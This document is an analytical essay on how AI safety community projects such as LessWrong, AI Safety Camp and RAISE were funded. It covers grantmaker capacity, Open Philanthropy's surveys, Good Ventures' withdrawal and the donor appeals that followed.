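One possible explanation is that small grants cost a lot to assess relative to their size. If a foundation employee spends 40 hours investigating each grant and her time costs $100 an hour, each investigation costs $4,000, which is 16 per cent of a $25,000 grant but only 0.2 per cent of a $2 million one.

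Suppose a foundation employee spends 40 hours investigating a grant, whether it is for $25,000 or $2 million. To make up for the cost of the investigation, the small project would have to do about 16 per cent more good per dollar than the large one. That isn't much if projects differ as much as most funders believe. The employee's limited hours are a bigger problem. She gives away $50,000 for each hour of work on the large grant, but only $625 on the small one. Giving away $2 million in grants of $25,000 would mean investigating 80 projects, which would take her 3,200 hours, or nearly two years.

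A foundation can spend less time on small grants, and Open Philanthropy did make some small ones. Its *Giving What We Can General Support* page lists grants of $22,450 to AI Safety Hungary, which ran seminars, and about $34,700 for a biosecurity course in Cambridge. Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research — Research Mentorship Program* lists a 2024 grant of $13,300 to a programme that matches aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, much as the camp once did.

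The cost of checking may explain why nobody at a foundation looked closely at RAISE, which sought $30,000, or at a reading group's expenses. It explains little about the camp, because a normal edition cost $313,000, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's first grant to LessWrong, and 40 hours of checking would have added little more than 1 per cent to that.

### Too few people to judge projects

In March 2019, while RAISE was short of money, its founder offered another explanation in *EA is vetting-constrained* (Alfrink, 2019). He argued that effective altruism had billions of dollars and many talented people looking for work, but too few people to judge new projects. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use the money and the people, and he knew at least five of the founders. He posted anonymously at first because he didn't want to jeopardise projects by criticising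 their potential funders.

Alfrink thought grantmakers seldom paid directly partly because they had very high standards, perhaps to protect the movement's reputation, but he also had evidence that they were short of time and expertise. One funder told a start-up that it couldn't assess the plan well and therefore relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still hadn't replied.

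Grantmakers only partly agreed. Denise Melchin, who helped run EA Funds' pool for building the effective altruism movement, received fewer applications than she expected and could have spent more time on them. Her fund supported about a quarter, and she was reasonably confident that another half weren't good enough. Looking further into the borderline cases usually confirmed her first impression. A year later, the fund was still receiving only about 12 applications a round.

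Claire Zabel, who investigated Open Philanthropy's first grant to LessWrong, thought most of the easy grants had already been made. The remaining projects needed more work because the team was inexperienced, the idea was vague, or the plan didn't match Open Philanthropy's goals. Staff had to advise these teams as well as assess them. She also suspected that lowering the standard would be bad for the world, though she didn't explain why.

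Others disagreed about what kind of evaluator was missing. One commenter thought it was senior researchers, who are busy and whom grantmakers have to consult about any ambitious alignment project. Another replied that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in, and that funders in effective altruism also relied heavily on the strength of the team.

A shortage of evaluators is hard to separate from high standards, because a funder willing to accept more failures can check less. One commenter made this point and suspected the standards were too high. The shortage also doesn't explain RAISE's failure well, since the Long-Term Future Fund did assess RAISE, and Habryka had specific doubts about the team's experience. The camp is a better example, because the same evaluator had assessed it for two funders and told the organisers he was too busy to look at it properly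 again.

Large organisations may not have received much scrutiny either. Another commenter quoted Open Philanthropy as admitting that it wasn't overseeing and vetting effective altruism organisations as closely as it wanted. Open Philanthropy also worried that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations, so some donors were presumably relying on checks that nobody had made.

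In 2021 Alfrink proposed that funders make a small first grant quickly, talk to the recipient regularly, and stop paying when they no longer believed in the project. One of RAISE's funders had done roughly this, talking to him for about an hour a month. That comes to 12 hours a year, or $1,200 at the rate in the earlier example, less than a third of the cost of a 40-hour investigation. Alfrink was grateful, because when the funder decided to stop, he finally knew he should quit. But short grants save the funder time partly by taking up more of the recipient's, and Alfrink had been fundraising constantly.

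Habryka made a version of the argument again seven years later in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), writing that foundations take years to build and that the best evaluators don't want to work for one particular philanthropist. He was promoting an alternative to foundations, but he also knew the problem well, having helped distribute more than $150 million in grants.

### Programmes that didn't suit the camp

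The camp rarely asked Open Philanthropy for money. Ellen explained in 2024 that the foundation's programmes supported individuals making early career decisions, university courses, selective schemes for highly talented young people, and careful communication about the issues. The camp had no university behind it and didn't select participants by its own judgement of who was most promising. In early 2023, the organisers sent a brief application to replace the money they had frozen after FTX collapsed, but Open Philanthropy turned it down.

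Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for training and for new organisations. Its listed grants include $203,959 in start-up costs for AI Safety Hub, and it recommended $660,000 to MATS, the selective programme that critics preferred to the camp. The camp was probably treated differently because of whom it admitted. By then it was accepting most of its applicants, which would be hard to present as a search for exceptional talent.

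Ellen had other reasons for keeping his distance from Open Philanthropy. He had heard that another training organisation had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and he and Linsefors weren't prepared to do that. This was hearsay, but a project that depends on one funder might well choose topics to please it. Ellen also admitted that his blunt public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies hadn't helped. Linsefors was preparing an application to a broader programme that year, but the camp's later budgets show no grant from it.

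More funders have since appeared, but many pay only for research. Lightcone complained in 2025 that a British government programme and the AI companies' own grant schemes couldn't support the infrastructure researchers use. For example, the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). A team at the camp could use those credits to run experiments, but the camp's organisers couldn't use them to cover their living costs.

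### What Open Philanthropy's surveys found

Large foundations may have seldom paid directly because the projects weren't good enough. For LessWrong, the best evidence against this explanation comes from Open Philanthropy's own surveys, which Lightcone used in its appeals. In 2020, about 200 people doing work that Open Philanthropy considered promising described what had helped them start that work or do it better. Open Philanthropy gave more weight to answers from people whose work it expected to matter more, then compared each organisation's total with its costs.

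| Organisation | Cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme | $9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

LessWrong did almost twice as well per dollar as 80,000 Hours. Projects look better by this measure when their staff work for little or nothing, which partly explains SPARC's remarkable result and also raises LessWrong's.

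The second survey, in 2023, had about 350 respondents. About 125 named 80,000 Hours among the four influences that had mattered most to them, and 40 named LessWrong, not counting another 45 who named Yudkowsky's writing. Habryka divided the totals by the organisations' budgets and got 6.8 mentions per $1 million for Lightcone, including LessWrong, and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this an abuse of numbers, and the difference is much too small to rank the two organisations.

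Both surveys had a serious selection bias. People whom LessWrong had helped into the field were likely to be invited, but someone who read it for a year, disliked it and chose another career would not have been. The surveys asked about harmful effects, but Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several grants to Lightcone, doubted that they captured these well. The weights also depended on Open Philanthropy's opinion of each person's work. If it overvalued the kind of research that LessWrong encouraged, the results would overstate LessWrong's value.

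Rose still thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. He was less sure what more money would achieve, because users write most of what makes a forum valuable. He guessed that the benefit of extra money fell perhaps 3 to 10 times as steeply for Lightcone as for many other grantees, though he called the numbers very made-up.

An extra dollar may achieve less than the average dollar did, and this could change which organisation deserves the next grant. Suppose an extra dollar achieves half as much as the average dollar did at 80,000 Hours, but only a fifth as much at LessWrong. Another point would then cost $176 at 80,000 Hours and $230 at LessWrong, so 80,000 Hours would be the better choice even though LessWrong had the better average.

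Rose also gave reasons to think more money would help. Lightcone's staff had taken large pay cuts, and good design can greatly improve online discussion. But his main point is strong when applied to a site that already has software, readers and writers. It is a clearer argument for paying enough to keep LessWrong running than for paying for everything Lightcone would like to do.

There is less evidence about the camp. Its organisers pointed out that it ranked first for average usefulness in a survey by the researcher Daniel Filan, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have assessed it in depth. Habryka's low opinion of its later projects affected other funders' decisions.

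### Good Ventures' exit

Judging by LessWrong's survey results, Open Philanthropy's staff are unlikely to have stopped supporting the site because they thought it had failed. In June 2024, Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures was leaving several areas that had received less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. He didn't publish a full list, but the areas included rationality community building, which supports people interested in LessWrong's ideas about reasoning. According to Habryka, even a small amount of this work could disqualify an organisation from funding when its main purpose was AI safety.

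Dustin Moskovitz explained his reasons in a long exchange with Habryka and others under the announcement. He objected when people reduced them to "PR risk". Each unusual area also took energy and attention, caused stress and could reduce his political influence, and he had less energy, attention and influence to spare than money. He thought rationalists' habit of judging an idea separately from its author's other beliefs made room for people with fringe opinions, and he didn't want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

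He had tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but couldn't predict well enough which grants he would later regret. He had also suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose projects itself. His staff told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway, and he had seen this happen. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for. Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019 for unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin.

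Habryka thought Moskovitz was trying too hard to defend everything he paid for. He argued that billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves, and the public mostly tolerates it. He also thought the unusual ideas Good Ventures was abandoning had attracted other donors, including Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. Moskovitz found it hard to believe they wouldn't have supported these causes without Open Philanthropy.

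Another commenter noticed that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned work Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of criticism but said he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR".

The yacht comparison isn't convincing, because people don't expect a yacht to reflect its owner's views on how to improve the world. The Boudin case shows that they do judge a philanthropist by his grants, even several steps removed. But Habryka was right that the new rule could exclude good AI safety work for largely unrelated reasons. Moskovitz accepted this, saying he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community, even if supporting it did more good than harm on average.

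Lightcone had lost some of its funding eight months before the announcement, when the October 2023 exit grant ended Open Philanthropy's support for its work outside LessWrong. Habryka said Open Philanthropy made that decision after six months of delays, and that its staff never asked what his grantmaking projects would cost. He thought they saw that work as a waste of time and money. Moskovitz later said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka from finding other funders for the field, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the field's dependence on his funding.

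Rose said that when Good Ventures left, Open Philanthropy hadn't yet decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, or how much to give, and he didn't know what it would have chosen. Good Ventures' decision best explains why the grants ended completely, but Lightcone might have lost some of the money anyway.

In October 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider returning to some of the areas it had stopped funding, including research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. The announcement didn't mention rationality community building, and Lightcone still considered itself excluded that December.

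### Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz in 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still makes very large grants for AI safety. As Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that had investigated misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. That grant was more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

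Coefficient Giving has also started *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to found organisations that take on important AI safety problems nobody is responsible for. It might suit some of the start-ups Alfrink had in mind in 2019, if they were ambitious enough. It's less obviously useful to a camp that needs another year's pay for two organisers, or to a forum that has to raise money every winter.

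Moskovitz has also tried giving through Habryka's new platform. He might contribute $10 million over the first year if the first round went well, according to *Lightcone Commons*. Funders there approve their own grants, so he keeps the control he wanted in 2024, though part of his fee would go to the team that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

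## What the projects had in common and what their funding says about the field

By 2026 LessWrong's team was helping Moskovitz and other wealthy donors give their money away, while still asking its own readers for donations. The other projects had fared very differently.

| Project | First payer | First sum | Main payer when best funded | What happened when that payer left | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
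| LessWrong | EA Grants and Eric Rogstad | $90,000 | Open Philanthropy | Its team appealed to the public and raised just over $2 million | Running, but dependent on yearly donations |
| AI Alignment Forum | Mostly LessWrong's funders | No separate budget | Open Philanthropy, through LessWrong's team | It survived because LessWrong did | Running as part of LessWrong |
| AI Safety Camp | Two organisations and three individuals | €13,614 | FTX | The organisers froze $255,000, worked unpaid and appealed to donors | Eleventh edition finished, raising money for a twelfth |
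| AISafety.com reading group | Søren Elverlin, with his time | No known cash | Elverlin | He hasn't left | Last known to be meeting weekly, in late 2025 |
| MIRIx groups | MIRI | Organisers' expenses | MIRI | MIRI ended the programme in 2024 | Closed |
| RAISE | Individuals and a few AI safety organisations | Not public | An unnamed research organisation | It ran out of money within months | Closed since 2019 |

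Unpaid or underpaid work kept nearly all of these projects going, including those with large funders. Lightcone's policy is to pay staff about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry, and salaries have fallen below that. If the $1.4 million it budgeted for core staff in 2024 was 70 per cent of their market value, they gave up about $600,000 that year. This estimate is rough because the budget included payroll taxes and health insurance, but it is four times the largest gift that any donor publicly mentioned making to that year's appeal. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, the camp's organisers offered to support ten projects if donors could give each organiser a basic income of $18,000.

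The largest funders of LessWrong and the camp also left for reasons that had little to do with the projects. FTX went bankrupt, and Moskovitz no longer wanted to be held responsible for the rationality community. An organiser who loses a funder this way can tell new donors that the work is as good as it was last year. RAISE couldn't tell them that, because its main funder had looked at the course and stopped paying for it.

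### Who could rescue a forum and who could rescue a camp

LessWrong's readers could afford to give much more than the camp's former participants. Habryka says many readers became rich by acting early on ideas from the site, such as buying cryptocurrency or Nvidia shares. Others work for AI companies. According to one commenter on Lightcone's latest appeal, senior technical staff at OpenAI earn about $900,000 a year in salary and shares.

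Another person gave roughly two weeks' income to that appeal, which would be about $35,000 for someone earning $900,000 and $1,900 for someone earning $50,000. At that rate, AI Safety Camp could raise the $126,000 it wanted for its twelfth edition from four people on the higher salary or about 65 on the lower one. Those 65 would equal one in eight of everyone who attended the first ten editions.

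People also use a forum for years, so a reader who donates is partly protecting something she expects to keep using. A camp participant may be grateful, but he loses nothing himself if there isn't another camp, because he has already attended one.

Lightcone also has more to sell. Its 2025 conference for bloggers made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. In November that year, 41 people came to Lighthaven for a month and published a blog post every day. They paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, although about half needed financial help, and sponsors added around $75,000. Lightcone still lost about $50,000 on the month, mainly because it couldn't rent the venue to anyone else. But the writers covered much of the cost of their programme, which the camp has never asked its research participants to do.

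Elverlin's reading group avoided these problems because it cost almost nothing and had no large funder to lose. It would presumably be in trouble if Elverlin lost interest.

### Conversation as a kind of research

People may have paid for these projects because they saw open conversation among amateurs as research in itself. Several organisers held this view. Salamon had wanted a single conversation so that people could build on each other's arguments. When Habryka listed what the old LessWrong had got right, his first item was that he could "contribute to intellectual progress, even without formal credentials". He thought universities made students wait far too long before letting them have opinions about their subject.

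Linsefors defended the variety of the camp's projects in a similar way. She thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment, and she believed people could explore new ideas properly only if nobody at the top chose the ideas for them.

Sometimes this worked very well. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published a LessWrong post on the "logit lens", a method for seeing what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its processing. David Bau, a prominent professor of interpretability, has used the post to introduce students to the subject. One person who saw him do this gave Lightcone $5,000.

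LessWrong's wider record is mixed. Habryka credits the site with taking AI, cryptocurrency and the Covid pandemic seriously before most people did. He also lists its worst predictions, among them that neural networks weren't promising and that politics could be ignored. Dismissing neural networks was a big mistake for a community whose main subject was AI. Its users evidently disagreed about this, because Habryka also credits the site with an early interest in deep learning, which uses neural networks. And recognizing early that AI matters doesn't amount to working out how to make it safe.

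The idea of conversation as research explains why people built these places better than it explains why institutions paid for them. Institutional funders seem to have been paying for community and training instead. EA Grants classed LessWrong as community support. Open Philanthropy's surveys asked people what had helped them into useful work or made them better at it, which is closer to how one would evaluate training than research. Even the camp's organisers said that most of its value came from what participants learned.

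It may describe some individual donors. The person who gave two weeks' income had also spent two weeks at Lighthaven that year, fallen behind on everything at home and become very tired. They considered saying that LessWrong had made them more productive, but couldn't say it seriously. They gave because they thought "we're on to something here".

### Users who pay for their own institutions

Many of Lightcone's donors gave out of gratitude, and so did some of AI Safety Camp's. Erik Leklem, who was moving into AI safety from a US government career in national security, contributed to the camp's latest appeal while taking part in one of its projects. He wanted to slow down AI development and to thank the camp for what it offered people like him.

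This fits a second explanation, in which the field saw itself as a community that looks after its own institutions. Lightcone now acts as fiscal sponsor for other projects, as CFAR once did for LessWrong, and doesn't charge the usual fee. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.2 million for AI Lab Watch and three other projects that would receive their grants through Lightcone. It also recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone itself, which had nearly run out of money the previous winter.

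The sizes of the gifts make this explanation less convincing. When Lightcone first lost its large funders, Buterin and McCaleb supplied most of what individuals gave, and much of the money in the next appeal must also have come in large gifts. Ordinary users helped, but a community isn't funding itself through shared effort if two people can give more than everyone else combined.

One very rich donor, Jaan Tallinn, also influenced how projects appealed to other donors. In the 2025 round of his Survival and Flourishing Fund, the software raised the evaluations of applicants who agreed to take some of their money as matching pledges, since their grants would also bring in outside money. Matching pledges made up about 28 per cent of the round. The fund sensibly hoped they would make projects more independent, but they also meant that the camp was appealing to its former participants partly on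 terms the fund had set.

Donors also have less control than club members would. A gift to Lightcone doesn't come with a vote on how to spend it. One researcher who valued LessWrong asked whether people could support the existing site without paying for new features, which he thought might make it worse. Another critic would have happily recommended Lighthaven to donors, but not the rest of Lightcone, and wanted the organisation to split into two or three.

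AI Safety Camp had resisted earmarking, but in a later appeal on Every.org it let donors choose between separate tracks, one of them for projects that aim to stop or pause AI. That choice would have suited Austin Chen, who had held back because he disliked the campaigning projects. Donors could also leave the decision to the organisers, and one gave $5,000 on that basis.

### A few outstanding people or many beginners

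A third explanation is that funders disagreed about who makes progress. Some wanted to find a few exceptional people, and others wanted to give many people a chance. The dispute between supporters of the camp and supporters of MATS, the more selective programme, is clear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The main group of evaluators, which had passed over the camp, recommended $289,000 for MATS, while the group focused on freedom, which had backed the camp, recommended nothing for MATS.

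But Tallinn was paying for both. A funder doesn't have to decide which side is right, because a cheap programme can be worth supporting even if it probably doesn't work. One former participant said of the camp that someone who put 80 per cent on the view that only top talent matters, and 20 per cent on casting a wider net, should probably still want it to continue.

This is because a place at the camp was, by the camp's own rough figures, 17 to 83 times cheaper than one at MATS. Suppose there is only a 20 per cent chance that the camp's places are worth anything. If they are, each would need to be worth only 6 to 30 per cent as much as a place at MATS for the camp to match MATS's expected good per dollar. That doesn't seem impossible, though the calculation assumes that the extra places would go to people as promising as the existing participants.

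Lucius Bushnaq thought four of the six people on his interpretability team at Apollo Research had been to the camp. Nobody knows how many would have joined the team without it. Another participant learned from the camp that policy research didn't suit them, while their research partner went on to do research professionally. A programme that admits only people likely to succeed will give fewer people the chance to find out that they don't want the job.

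The two sides are also closer than their arguments suggest. The organisers wrote in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they were looking for thoughtful project leads who might one day become well-known researchers. The camp is also searching for talent, then, but it lets people try first and sees who does well. It has since become a little stricter, and plans to examine each project's assumptions more rigorously before accepting it.

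We can learn even less about this dispute from LessWrong's funding, because the same gifts paid for both an open site and a restricted forum. A donor who believed in a small group of experts and one who believed in open debate could each give $1,000 and feel they had supported the approach they preferred.

### Taking whatever money there was

The simplest explanation is that the organisers had no theory of funding and took what they could get. Lightcone didn't choose to depend on individual donors. Habryka said it felt "pretty crazy" that such central infrastructure had to rely on them, and he promised to apply to any institution that would consider it. AI Safety Camp used grants from FTX until they stopped, then turned to the public. It later thanked its donors for getting it "out of a pickle", which suggests that public fundraising wasn't its first choice.

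This explains the timing of the public appeals better than the other three accounts, but it doesn't explain why organisers sometimes made it harder for themselves to raise money. Ellen and Linsefors weren't willing to choose research topics to please Open Philanthropy. Ellen also said they didn't try to gain prestige, and he liked the name "AI Safety Camp" because it put off people who wanted to be admired. Habryka wanted to limit how much money Lightcone took from employees of AI companies. These decisions could all cost a project money, so the people who made them must have had something in mind that they wanted to protect.

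The community's beliefs had affected both who had money and what they wanted to do with it. Some of LessWrong's donors had become rich partly through ideas they found on the site, and Tallinn was already worried about AI.

Availability therefore explains why the projects asked individuals for help, but not why so many people gave. LessWrong's readers could have let the site close or left Buterin to pay. The idea of a community looking after its own institutions seems about right for the period after 2022, though a few members paid much more than the others.

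### Freedom from a foundation's reputation

Individual donors gave these projects a way to survive after one foundation decided they were bad for its reputation. A pooled fund couldn't fully do this, because the charity that handled the donors' money had to protect its own reputation, even if the donors might not have minded the risk. In EA Funds' announcement that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing, Caleb Parikh wrote that some of the unusual grants he most wanted to make created reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism and the wider movement. Lightcone also expects no further grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund, because it thinks the fund's new leaders will be more worried about being associated with Lightcone.

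According to the Lightcone Commons website, funders "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees". Habryka designed the platform to avoid this, and promised in *Lightcone Commons* that no funder or evaluator could block another's grant. Tallinn, the platform's largest funder, has already given to an unusually wide range of causes, including AI safety, research on living longer and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

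A project still needs someone to recommend it, and the people doing so know each other well. When the platform launched, seven evaluators had agreed to take part in its first round, including Habryka himself, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of MIRI and Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz had named Lightcone his first choice for donors in any category. He disclosed that he sat on the board of CFAR, LessWrong's former sponsor, and had known everyone involved for a long time.

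Rules can deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. Soares and Malo Bourgon, another leader of MIRI, were in the main group of evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. That group recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the group focused on freedom recommended $1.56 million. The freedom group, which included Mowshowitz, recommended $26,000 for Lightcone, while the main group recommended $1.25 million. The fund doesn't explain individual amounts, but the most likely reason for this pattern is that the fund stopped evaluators from recommending money for organisations they were close to.

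Such rules are less useful when the evaluators agree with each other. People who have read the same website for fifteen years may make the same mistake about a project even if none of them has met its organisers. One of Lightcone's critics thought LessWrong's weighted voting made this worse.

Personal ties also seem to have helped the first camp get its earliest money. A friend may already know what a foundation employee would need 40 hours to find out. Relying on such ties disadvantages people like Toon Alfrink of RAISE, who started with few contacts among funders, and anyone whose friends misjudge them.

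### Critics outside and doubts inside

Some people outside the community think its closeness is a problem for the public. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that a movement devoted to clear thinking produced abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy. He thinks this history matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them about AI.

A donor could fairly answer that other people's bad behaviour doesn't make LessWrong's software worse or the camp's projects less useful. Habryka objected to Good Ventures judging projects by their associations when it made its decision. But Moskovitz's worry about his reputation gave outsiders some influence, because he might stop paying for something if enough of them objected. Tallinn or an anonymous reader with cryptocurrency can ignore them, which protects unpopular work whether or not it deserves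 its reputation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lightcone's donors, had a related doubt. He thought the future might depend mostly on whether powerful people take the risks from AI seriously, and that they might be more likely to listen to esteemed professors than to "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". If so, LessWrong could have done more harm than good by making the community the best-known source of these ideas. He gave anyway, because he had found Lightcone unusually honest and expected it to be a force for good overall.

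Lightcone's own evidence of influence raises another doubt. Habryka says LessWrong's ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest companies building advanced AI. This does show, as he intended, that important people read the site, but those leaders went on to build the technology that many of LessWrong's donors want to slow down or stop.

The same companies may soon supply much of the field's money. In late 2025 Habryka guessed that Anthropic's employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of funding, which she put at $40 billion a year, depended on AI companies' stock market listings. Chen noted that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Habryka thought Lightcone was too hostile to the companies to be an ideal home for this money, but he planned to help distribute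 it because he couldn't see anyone else doing the job well. Many of the new donors could be grateful LessWrong readers who don't care what a foundation thinks of the site, though they would also own shares in a company whose conduct people there often criticise.
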